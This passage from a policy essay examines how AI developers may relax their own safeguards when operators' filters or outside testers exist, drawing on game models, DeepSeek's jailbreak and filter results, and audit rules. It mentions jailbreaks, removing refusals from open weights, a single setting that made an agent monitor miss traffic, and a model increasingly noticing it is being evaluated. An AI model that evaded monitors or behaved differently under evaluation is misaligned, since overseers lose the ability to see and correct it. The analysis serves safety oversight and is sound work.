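For a weak rule to backfire in the model, customers must also be willing to pay more for a safer product. Otherwise, neither company would add any safety without a rule, so there would be no voluntary safety work for a rule to reduce. Customers might pay more for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong medical answers, but they have less reason to pay more for one that refuses to help somebody else make a weapon. For that kind of harm, the model gives no reason to expect a weak rule to backfire.

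The theorems cover one developer and one operator. A developer that sells to many industries would have less reason to respond to a rule in just one of them by neglecting safety. But Laufer and colleagues worked an example with three operators in different industries under the same safety floor, and safety fell in all three. They left competition between operators for future work.

In the game an operator can only add to the safety it receives, but real operators can also reduce it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model can weaken its safety features, sometimes by accident. A developer might train its model to refuse to give advice on chemical weapons, and an operator's further training could undo this. Williams et al. expect governments will have to require developers to guard against such changes. They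 would regulate the companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

The game also produces no offset when operators install filters by choice. Suppose there is no rule and the operator's cost of filters, c₁, falls from 1 to 0.5. The operator then adds 0.50 instead of 0.25. The developer still adds 0.25, because each unit of safety earns it the same amount however safe the product already is, so safety rises to 0.75. Only the legal floor causes crowding out in this game, whereas a voluntary filter was enough in the earlier models of harm, because the developer's next dollar was worth less when an outside layer had already removed some of the risk.

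Operators in Tsoy's model, by contrast, aim for a particular level of safety and make up whatever the developer hasn't supplied, even without a rule. A floor below that level therefore changes nothing, because the developer could already leave safety work to them, and a floor above it never reduces the developer's investment. The developer can still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates cover only part of the value its safety work creates. If it serves enough operators, however, it may do so much safety work that they have no reason to add any.

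Whether Tsoy's or Laufer's model fits better depends on how operators choose their filters. Tsoy's resembles an operator that tests the finished product and buys as much filtering as it needs. Laufer's is closer to one that installs a standard filter on whatever AI model it receives, and a weak rule would change that operator's behaviour more. Many small businesses probably install standard filters because testing a model is expensive, but nobody seems to have measured this.

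Laufer says that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets requirements for both developers of general-purpose models and companies that build applications. The model's result is a warning about laws that cover only the companies that build applications.

### Announced handovers and quiet relaxation

A developer may put less effort into a model's own safety because it expects operators to run filters. If it tells them that the model needs extra protection, and ideally how much, they can add that protection or choose a different model. Otherwise, they may install a filter that was strong enough for the previous version but is too weak for the new one.

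DeepSeek's paper is a clear example of an announced handover because it gives results for the model with and without the filter. The company wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination, crime and privacy. It asked the model each question directly, then again with a jailbreak, which is added text designed to trick a model into answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o model classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal.

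| Model | Questions | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Refused without filter | Refused with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Direct | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| R1 | Direct | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| V3 | Jailbreak | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |
| R1 | Jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers a service based on R1 run a similar filter, and it published the full review prompt for others to adapt. Jailbroken copies of R1 gave unsafe answers 20 times as often without the filter as with it, so the safety of these services depends heavily on whether operators follow that advice.

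The filter's strength also varied with the kind of request. It let through about 5% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks but about a third of its unsafe answers to direct questions. An operator that had seen only the jailbreak results would greatly overestimate how well the filter handles direct questions. Even the jailbreak result may overstate the filter's strength, because DeepSeek randomly combined its questions with stock jailbreak instructions, whereas a determined attacker would also try to fool the reviewing model.

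Filters can block safe answers, which gives operators a reason to do without them. When DeepSeek added the filter to R1 for the direct questions, refusals rose by 21.7 percentage points but unsafe answers fell by only 16.7. The other five points, almost a quarter of the extra refusals, replaced safe answers that customers could have used. The test questions were all on sensitive subjects, so operators can't use this result to estimate how often the filter would interfere with ordinary business.

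R1 was also less safe than V3 before any filtering, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. A developer that had come to rely on its filter would produce this pattern, in which the newer model is less safe on its own and the filter blocks most of the extra unsafe answers. If R1 alone had been as safe as V3, and the filter had still let through a third of unsafe answers, about 5.9% of answers to direct questions would have been unsafe instead of 8.5%.

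The comparison doesn't establish that the filter was the reason. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also found signs that R1 was much less safe than V3, and suggested that R1's reasoning training might be the cause. The study noted that R1 had not been through extensive safety training. DeepSeek might have skipped that training because it had a filter, was in a hurry, or cared more about reasoning. DeepSeek's paper doesn't settle the matter, and two models are too few to separate these explanations.

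DeepSeek's openness lets outsiders examine a model separately from its filters. When a company offers a model only through its own service, outsiders usually see the combined effect of the two. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, but suggested that a separate check for policy violations, which intercepted unsafe requests, might have played an important part in o3-mini's result. The comparison was therefore partly between an unfiltered model and a filtered one. If a developer made the model itself less safe behind such a filter, the combined score might hardly change, and an operator that later ran the model without the filter would be the first to discover the change.

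OpenAI also left some safety work to operators when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers and businesses that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a model card instead of its usual system card because other people would build the systems around the models. Meta went further with its Llama models by supplying a separate model, Llama Guard, that operators can use to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Operators then don't have to build their own filter, though they still have to install it.

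Operators can see from these announcements that there is a gap, but the announcements are much less precise than DeepSeek's figures. An operator told only that extra safeguards may be necessary can't work out whether a filter that stops 90% of harmful answers is enough.

Developers of open-weight models also differ in what they report about safeguards built into the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documents for ten widely used model families, including R1, gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. It looked for five practices, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to resist tampering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had published a paper on tests of tampering and a paragraph on training data, but didn't mention the other three practices. Developers may do things they don't report, so these gaps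 are better evidence of what operators can learn from the documents than of how much care the developer took. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards in general also tell operators too little.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls the developers of open-weight models the first line of defence and urges them to build protections into the models. It warns that these protections may remain underused unless developers have stronger incentives or clearer rules. To an outside observer, underuse caused by weak incentives would look much like crowding out by operators' filters. None of these documents shows whether developers did more safety work before operators began to run filters.

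### When only some operators run a filter

Even an announced handover can raise the total risk, because some operators won't act on the announcement. Suppose a developer's model lets through 2% of harmful requests, and no operator runs a filter. Then 80% of operators install filters that stop 90% of the harmful requests that reach them. The developer sees that filters have become common and relaxes its own safeguards until they let through 10%.

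| Situation | Operators with a filter (80%) | Operators without one (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filters | – | 2% | 2% |
| Filters added, developer unchanged | 0.2% | 2% | 0.56% |
| Filters added, developer relaxes | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |

If the developer hadn't relaxed, the average would have fallen to 0.56%. Instead it rises to 2.8%, which is higher than before anyone had a filter, and the offset is about 156%. Four in five operators have a safer product than they started with, so most of the developer's customers would report that the change had gone well, but the rate for the remaining operators is five times what it was.

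The developer mistakenly judges the filters by how well they work where operators have installed them. There they let through 10% of what reaches them, but the average over all operators, including those without filters, is 28%. A developer that took this into account could relax only to about 7% before the average rose above its old level of 2%. If it relaxed to 10%, about 89% of operators would need a filter to keep the average at 2%.

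This assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly among operators, but people with bad intentions have a reason to look for those without filters. If half of all harmful requests went to the 20% of operators without filters, the average would be 5.5% after the developer relaxed, compared with 1.1% if it hadn't. Uneven use matters less for accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, because ordinary customers don't choose a product for its lack of a filter.

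DeepSeek's figures for R1 give a rough idea of the size of the problem. If 80% of the companies running R1 had a filter as good as DeepSeek's, and all received the same jailbreaks as in its test, about 21% of answers would be unsafe on average, compared with 4.3% if every company had such a filter. The 20% of companies without a filter would produce about five-sixths of the unsafe answers. The 80% is invented, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many operators run filters.

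Such a count would be hard to make. Williams and colleagues describe the companies and people who adapt models as numerous and spread around the world, ranging from individuals to large corporations. The smallest are probably the least likely to have a filter, because they have fewer staff to run one and lose more when a needless refusal drives a customer away.

A developer that offers its model only through its own service can avoid the problem by running the filter itself for every operator. It can also make a filter a condition of access and check that operators comply. It loses both options when it publishes the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did in 2026 with its Kimi K3 model.

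The share of operators with a filter hardly matters for the most serious misuse of an open-weight model, because an attacker can download the model, run it without an operator and remove its refusals with further training. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came close to this version on most biology tests. A developer that tests a model this way is judging it without any outside safeguards, so operators' filters give it no reason to accept a more dangerous model.

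## Measuring the offset and keeping internal safeguards in place

While an outside safeguard is working, customers and regulators see little sign that a developer's internal safeguards have weakened, because fewer harmful requests may succeed than before. Measuring how much of the outside safeguard's benefit was lost requires testing the internal safeguards separately and comparing them with how they performed before the outside safeguard was added.

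### Testing the internal safeguards alone

To measure the offset for an operator's filter, a tester sends the same harmful requests to the old and new versions of the model, each with the filter off and then on.

| Version | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Old, from before the filter arrived | 10% | 1% |
| New | 30% | 3% |

The figures come from the first example, where the offset was 22%. The old version with the filter on shows what would have happened if the developer had changed nothing.

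That measurement also separates the effect of a developer's response from the effect of flaws that the two layers share. Suppose the old version with the filter on lets through 4%, because some requests fool both layers, and the new version lets through 6%. Multiplying the original rates would give an expected 1%. Three of the five points above that come from the shared flaws, though someone who overlooked those flaws might blame the developer for all five. The filter should have removed six points, and the developer's relaxation cancelled two of them, an offset of 33%.

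Today's testers have to test the old version again, because last year's result is not comparable with this year's. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the way testers sample, so it can change even if the model stays the same. Testing both versions on new questions also prevents a developer from looking better simply because it trained the new model on the old ones.

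Evaluators can't turn off outside testing for comparison. The closest substitute is to examine the version the developer was ready to release before the tester reported anything, which shows how safe the model would have been on the developer's work alone. Percentages don't show whether a release is wider or more ambitious, so the record also needs the number of users and what the new model can do.

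A few hundred requests are enough to tell a harmful-answer rate of 10% from one of 30%, but rare harms are much harder to measure. If the true rates were 0.01% and 0.03%, a tester who sent 1,000 requests to each version would see no harmful answers from either about two times in three. Kaur does a similar calculation for a set of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. If a model gives no harmful answers on such a set, the odds that its true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by less than a third.

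Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weakly protected model and 10% of the time against a strongly protected one. A single failed attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would at the 0.1% rate. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence about which one is being tested, however high its success rate. For the rarest and worst harms, though, the offset probably can't be measured directly, so evidence about the developer's effort has to be used instead.

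### Comparing developers that gained a layer at different times

A developer's safeguards may also weaken for reasons unrelated to the outside layer, such as a rival's launch. Comparing developers that gained the layer at different times helps separate these causes. For example, testers could measure how much two companies' own safeguards let through when one company gets an outside layer in January and the other in July.

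| Company | December | June | Following December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside layer from January | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| B, outside layer from July | 12% | 14% | 23% |

In the first half of the year, A's rate rises by eight points and B's by two, which suggests that the layer accounts for six points of A's rise. In the second half, B's rate rises by nine points and A's by two, which suggests that the layer accounts for seven points of B's rise. A rival's launch in January might explain the first gap but would hardly explain the second as well. If only A had been measured, the outside layer would have seemed to cause its whole ten-point rise.

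If B starts to relax its own safeguards in spring because it knows the layer is coming, the comparison fails, since B no longer shows what happens without one. Drawing lots for who goes first would stop the most careful company from volunteering early, but with so few leading developers, one unusual company could still decide the result.

A comparison within one developer avoids some of these problems. Outside testers could randomly choose five of ten subjects to test and tell the developer which ones before it plans its own work. If the developer's tests then find fewer deliberately planted flaws in those five subjects than in the other five, it is relying on the outside testers. The result would overstate the loss in internal testing if the developer had moved staff from the covered subjects to the uncovered ones, which may be sensible.

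### The internal catch rate

Each time outside testers report, they can also provide an easier measure, the internal catch rate, which is the share of the faults they found that the developer had already found. If outsiders find 30 faults in a model and the developer had already recorded 20 of them, the rate is 67%. If they find 30 in the next model and the developer had recorded only 10 of them, the rate has fallen to 33%.

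The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many faults nobody found. Suppose the developer's full list had 40 faults at the first release and 20 at the second. If the two sides search independently, the developer's catching two-thirds of the outsiders' finds at the first release suggests that it caught about two-thirds of all faults, so there were about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so nobody found about 10. The second release also had about 60 faults, but the lists contain only 40, so nobody found about 20. Working alone, the developer would have missed about 20 at the first release. By the second, the outsiders are only replacing what the developer has stopped finding, and the offset is 100%.

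This method, called capture-recapture, works badly on short lists. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, applies it to a case where one reviewer found no defects and another found 12. The formula corrected for small numbers gives a total of 12, as if the second reviewer had missed nothing. The method also assumes that the two sides find faults independently, but in practice both tend to find the obvious ones. This makes the estimated catch rate too high and the estimate of missed faults too low.

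Chance affects the rate as well. A developer that truly catches two-thirds of faults would usually score between 50% and 83% on a sample of 30, so a fall to 33% is hard to attribute to chance, but a fall to 53% is not. Chance also affects which faults a search finds. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which measured how well AI models rediscover known software vulnerabilities, a single scan found, on average, only 68% of what four identical scans by the same model found. A developer that ran the same scanner with the same care before every release would still record a different set of faults each time.

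The most serious problem with the catch rate is that a developer may repair the faults it finds before it hands the model over. Suppose outsiders would have found 30 faults, 20 of which the developer had also found, and the developer fixes 15 of those 20. The outsiders now find 15 faults, five of which the developer knew about, so the catch rate is 33% instead of 67%. This is the same alarming figure as before, but here the developer's repairs caused it. To avoid this error, outsiders need a copy of the model from before the repairs.

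| Another reason for a lower catch rate | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The outsiders improved, or had more access | Their hours, methods and access, and their results on the previous model when they test it again |
| The model has new abilities, and so new kinds of fault | The type and severity of each fault |
| The developer repaired its finds first | A dated copy of the model from before the repairs |
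| The outsiders saw the developer's list and looked elsewhere | The date on which each side saw the other's results |
| The two sides count faults differently | Matching rules agreed in advance, and steps to reproduce each fault |
| Competition shortened everyone's testing | The same figures for developers with no new outside layer |

Better access has already turned up faults that a developer had missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so that monitoring missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of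 Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's catch rate for these faults is zero by definition, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic had relaxed. This was the first such assessment of any leading developer, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. To calculate a useful rate, METR would also have to count the faults that Anthropic already knew about.

A high catch rate can mislead too. If a developer gives outsiders little time or access, they will report only obvious faults, nearly all of which the developer will already have on its list. The rate also counts trivial and dangerous faults equally. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a different measure, the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. It gives more weight to common failures but not to severe ones, so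 neither measure replaces a judgement about which faults matter.

Developers and testers don't yet keep such records in a comparable form. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), there is little consensus on how outside assessments should work, what they should cover, or how to disclose and act on the results. Developers have also promised few checks on their own tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on having third parties repeat its internal evaluations, because it had said only that it "may use additional external evaluators".

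### Why a company can't count its auditor

Accounting regulators have long tried to stop companies from leaning on their auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of American public companies, deals with this in *AS 2201*, its current standard for audits of internal controls. Four of its provisions matter here:

1. The auditor's work is not part of the company's internal controls.
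2. Managers have to state in writing that they did not use the auditor's work as a basis for their own assessment of the controls. If they refuse, the auditor should withdraw or decline to give an opinion.
3. If the auditor finds a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors, and the company's controls would not have detected it, this is an indicator of a material weakness.
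4. An absence of errors in the accounts doesn't prove that a control works. The auditor has to test the control itself.

Suppose an auditor notices in February that a company has overstated its revenue by $40 million, and the company corrects the figure before publishing its accounts. Investors see the right number, but the company still has to ask whether its own controls would have caught the error. If they would not have, and the auditor concludes that a material weakness remained at the end of the year, the auditor must publish an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the published accounts are accurate.

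The second provision stops managers from citing the auditor as a safeguard, but nobody can stop them from privately relying on one. The third discourages this, because each large error that only the auditor catches counts as evidence against the company.

The PCAOB's original standard, which the SEC published for comment in *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), was stricter. It treated a material misstatement that the auditor found first as a "strong indicator" of a material weakness, even if managers later corrected it. Lawyers at Nixon Peabody noted, in a summary republished as FindLaw's *Proposed PCAOB Accounting Standard No. 2*, that this applied even though managers might still be finishing the accounts while the auditors were checking them.

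In its *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005), the SEC's staff reported that, as a side effect, some managers had become reluctant to ask auditors technical questions or show them early drafts, for fear that the auditors would record a deficiency. The staff replied that errors in a draft should not in themselves count as a deficiency. The finding should depend on whether the company's process for preparing its accounts was sound, regardless of who had found the error.

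The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the original for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. A reorganisation adopted in 2015 renumbered it AS 2201. The current text keeps, almost word for word, the ban on relying on the auditor. But it drops the word "strong", and an error now counts only if the circumstances indicate that the company's own controls would have missed it.

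The SEC's staff also heard in 2005 that the new requirements had led companies to improve their controls. Those requirements included an assessment by managers and an outside audit as well as the ban on reliance, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the ban.

### An equivalent rule for AI developers

Under an AI version of the rule, the developer would file a report before seeing any outside results. It would list the tests it had run, the faults it had found, and the tests it had dropped since its last model, and say whether it would release the model on this evidence alone. It could file the report with the outside tester or a regulator. If it wanted to keep the report secret for a time, it could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

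Filing first makes it possible to measure the catch rate, since nobody can later add the outsiders' finds to the developer's list. It also exposes a developer that treats a clean outside result as permission to release. If the filing says that the developer is not yet ready to release, and it releases a week after a clean result with no further work of its own, it relied on the outside test to make the decision.

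Faults found by outsiders would then count against the developer's testing. Suppose an outsider discovers that a model will help attack the software that runs a power grid, and the developer blocks the attack within a day. By analogy with the accounting rule, the repair would not be enough. The developer would have to show that its own tests would have found the fault before release, or else report a gap, add a test for faults of that kind, and prove on the next model that the test works. An outside report that found no faults would not be evidence that the internal tests were effective.

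The accounting rule's side effect is likely to be worse in AI, where much outside testing is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company, could expose well-meaning developers to legal and reputational harm while shielding those that refuse to take part. Counting every fault that outsiders find against the developer would make this problem worse. Counting only serious faults found after the developer has declared its own testing complete would help, because the developer could still ask for outside help early. A rule that bound every large developer would also remove the advantage of refusing.

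A developer could still protect its record by limiting what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer explain any request it denies. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish, as one way to manage legal risk. Such a clause would undo the rule, since the developers with the worst catch rates would have the most reason to withdraw.

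### Minimum duties, notice and surprise

Insurers try to keep policyholders careful through deductibles and risk-based premiums. Regulators and contracts can also require care directly. Minimum duties on both the developer and the operator prevent either from leaving all the work to the other, as the game with two safety floors showed. The developer's minimum should be a required result on tests run with the outside safeguards switched off, because a company can meet a target for staff or hours while doing worse work.

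A legal minimum for the developer's own safeguards limits the offset but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a developer's safeguards let through 2% of harmful requests, the law allows up to 5%, and an operator adds a filter that lets through 10% of what reaches it. If the developer relaxes its safeguards as far as the law allows, 0.5% of harmful requests get through both layers instead of 0.2%, which offsets 17% of the filter's benefit. Without the minimum, the developer could relax its safeguards until the filter's whole benefit was gone.

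Developers and operators could also have a duty to warn each other before weakening a safeguard. A developer would tell operators before releasing a version that refuses fewer dangerous requests, and an operator would tell the developer before removing its filter. American company law has a rough precedent. The 2004 release describes senior officers' duty to certify every quarter that they have disclosed any change likely to materially affect the company's controls.

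A developer may adjust an AI model every few days, so a quarter is a long time between checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit conclusions list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. An opinion that a model was safe behind a given filter would expire when the filter changed. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Existing duties are narrower or less frequent. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor once a year.

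Notice may encourage the risk compensation it is meant to control, because a developer that knows exactly how good an operator's filter is can cut its own safeguards more confidently than one that has to guess. An informed developer will at least avoid relying on a filter that is weaker than it believes or no longer there. Detailed notices would also interest attackers, so the companies would probably have to keep them confidential.

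Surprise tests can detect safeguards that are strong only when the developer expects a test. If a developer weakens its safeguards for 30% of the year, between announced tests, a test on a random day has a 30% chance of detecting this, and four such tests have a 76% chance of detecting it at least once. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

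Surprise tests are harder to run inside an AI company. Attacking a live monitoring system can set off false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts, but a visible label would also reveal the test to them. Even when staff don't know about a test, the model may recognise it. During one stage of OpenAI's o3 training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%.

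### Credit for outside layers in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes one must decide how much credit to give safeguards that someone else runs. Suppose at most 2% of harmful requests may get through, and tests show that an operator's filter lets through 10% of those that reach it. The table shows how far a developer whose own safeguards let through exactly 2% could relax them and stay within the limit once the filter is added.

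| Credit for the filter | Developer may let through | Combined rate | Rate if the filter goes | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Reduced, as if the filter let through half | 4% | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |
| Full | 20% | 2% | 20% | 100% |

If the safety case gives the outside filter full credit, the developer can weaken internal safeguards enough to cancel the filter's entire benefit. If it gives no credit, the filter only adds to the safety margin, and the developer stays within the risk limit even if the filter fails. Partial credit lets the developer save some money with a modest loss of safety.

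To give any credit, the writer needs to know what each layer contributes separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure this for a hypothetical AI assistant. In the main evaluation, a red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. When the developer would have banned a red team member's account, it tells them so and adds time to their score instead. A different red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, which determines the time added for each ban. Finally, a model converts the total time into an estimate of how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would do.

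Suppose attackers need ten hours to get past the filters, trigger three bans in the process, and need eight hours to get a new account after each ban. Together, the safeguards delay them by 34 hours. If identity checks weakened and a new account took only one hour, the total would fall to 13. Because the two evaluations are separate, anyone can recalculate the total without starting again.

Clymer and colleagues handled bans separately for convenience, since a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. The separation also works well for outside safeguards. One of their examples of an identity check is login.gov, a US government sign-in service that an AI developer does not control.

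Their argument is weakest in its claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which matters most for outside layers. It supports this claim with the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. But an operator or government that runs one of the layers is an outsider who can remove it, so the claim then needs other support, such as a contract, a duty of notice and repeated tests.

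The example also suggests how much notice is enough. The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation where attackers suddenly find a way past all the safeguards, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a month is fast enough. By the same reasoning, an operator could give a month's notice, or even a few weeks less, before removing a filter and still leave the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues call their figures highly uncertain and warn that a month would be far too slow for a harm an attacker could cause in days.

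Under the accounting rules, a company's auditor does not count as part of the company's controls, but a firm that does part of its bookkeeping, such as a payroll provider, can count if there is evidence that the provider's controls work. A report that only describes those controls is not evidence that they work. The auditor has to consider how old the tests of the controls are and whether anything has changed since. If the provider's controls work only when the company does its part, the auditor also checks that the company does.

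An outside tester of AI models resembles the auditor, and an operator's filter resembles the payroll provider. By analogy, a developer writing a safety case would give no credit for the chance that a tester will find what the developer missed, but some credit for a filter that has passed recent tests. The developer would give less credit if only some operators had installed the filter, and none if the filter's maker had assumed that the model would refuse most dangerous requests and the developer had since relaxed those refusals.

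### When it makes sense to cut back

Requiring developers to keep their own safeguards can waste money where an outside safeguard works better. Suppose a model has 20 faults of one kind. Outside specialists find 90% of them, and the developer's own tests, which cost $1 million, find 50%. If the two searches are independent, the specialists alone leave two faults, and adding the developer's tests reduces that to one. If the same $1 million would find five faults in an area that no outsider examines, a rule requiring the duplicate tests leaves the model with four more faults than if the money were spent there.

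Under the PCAOB's standard, a company can point to another control that compensates for a missing one, provided it is precise enough to catch a material error. The PCAOB also doesn't expect auditors to test redundant controls, "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". For the worst harms from AI, redundancy usually is the objective, because either layer may fail. The case for letting a developer cut back its internal safeguards is therefore strongest for common and reversible harms.

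For those harms, regulators could let a developer weaken a safeguard if it declares the change first and someone tests the result. The developer would name the safeguard, the outside layer it was relying on, and where the money saved would go. Testers would then measure the remaining safeguards with the outside layer on and off. Where the money goes matters because the saving in the example improves safety only if the developer spends it on the neglected subject. If the developer keeps the money, the model ends up with one more fault than before.

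Permission would also have to end when the outside safeguard does. When the UK institute lost access in September, a developer that had stopped its own tests for the same dangers would have had to restart them immediately or delay its release. It could have restarted them only if it still employed people who knew how to run them.
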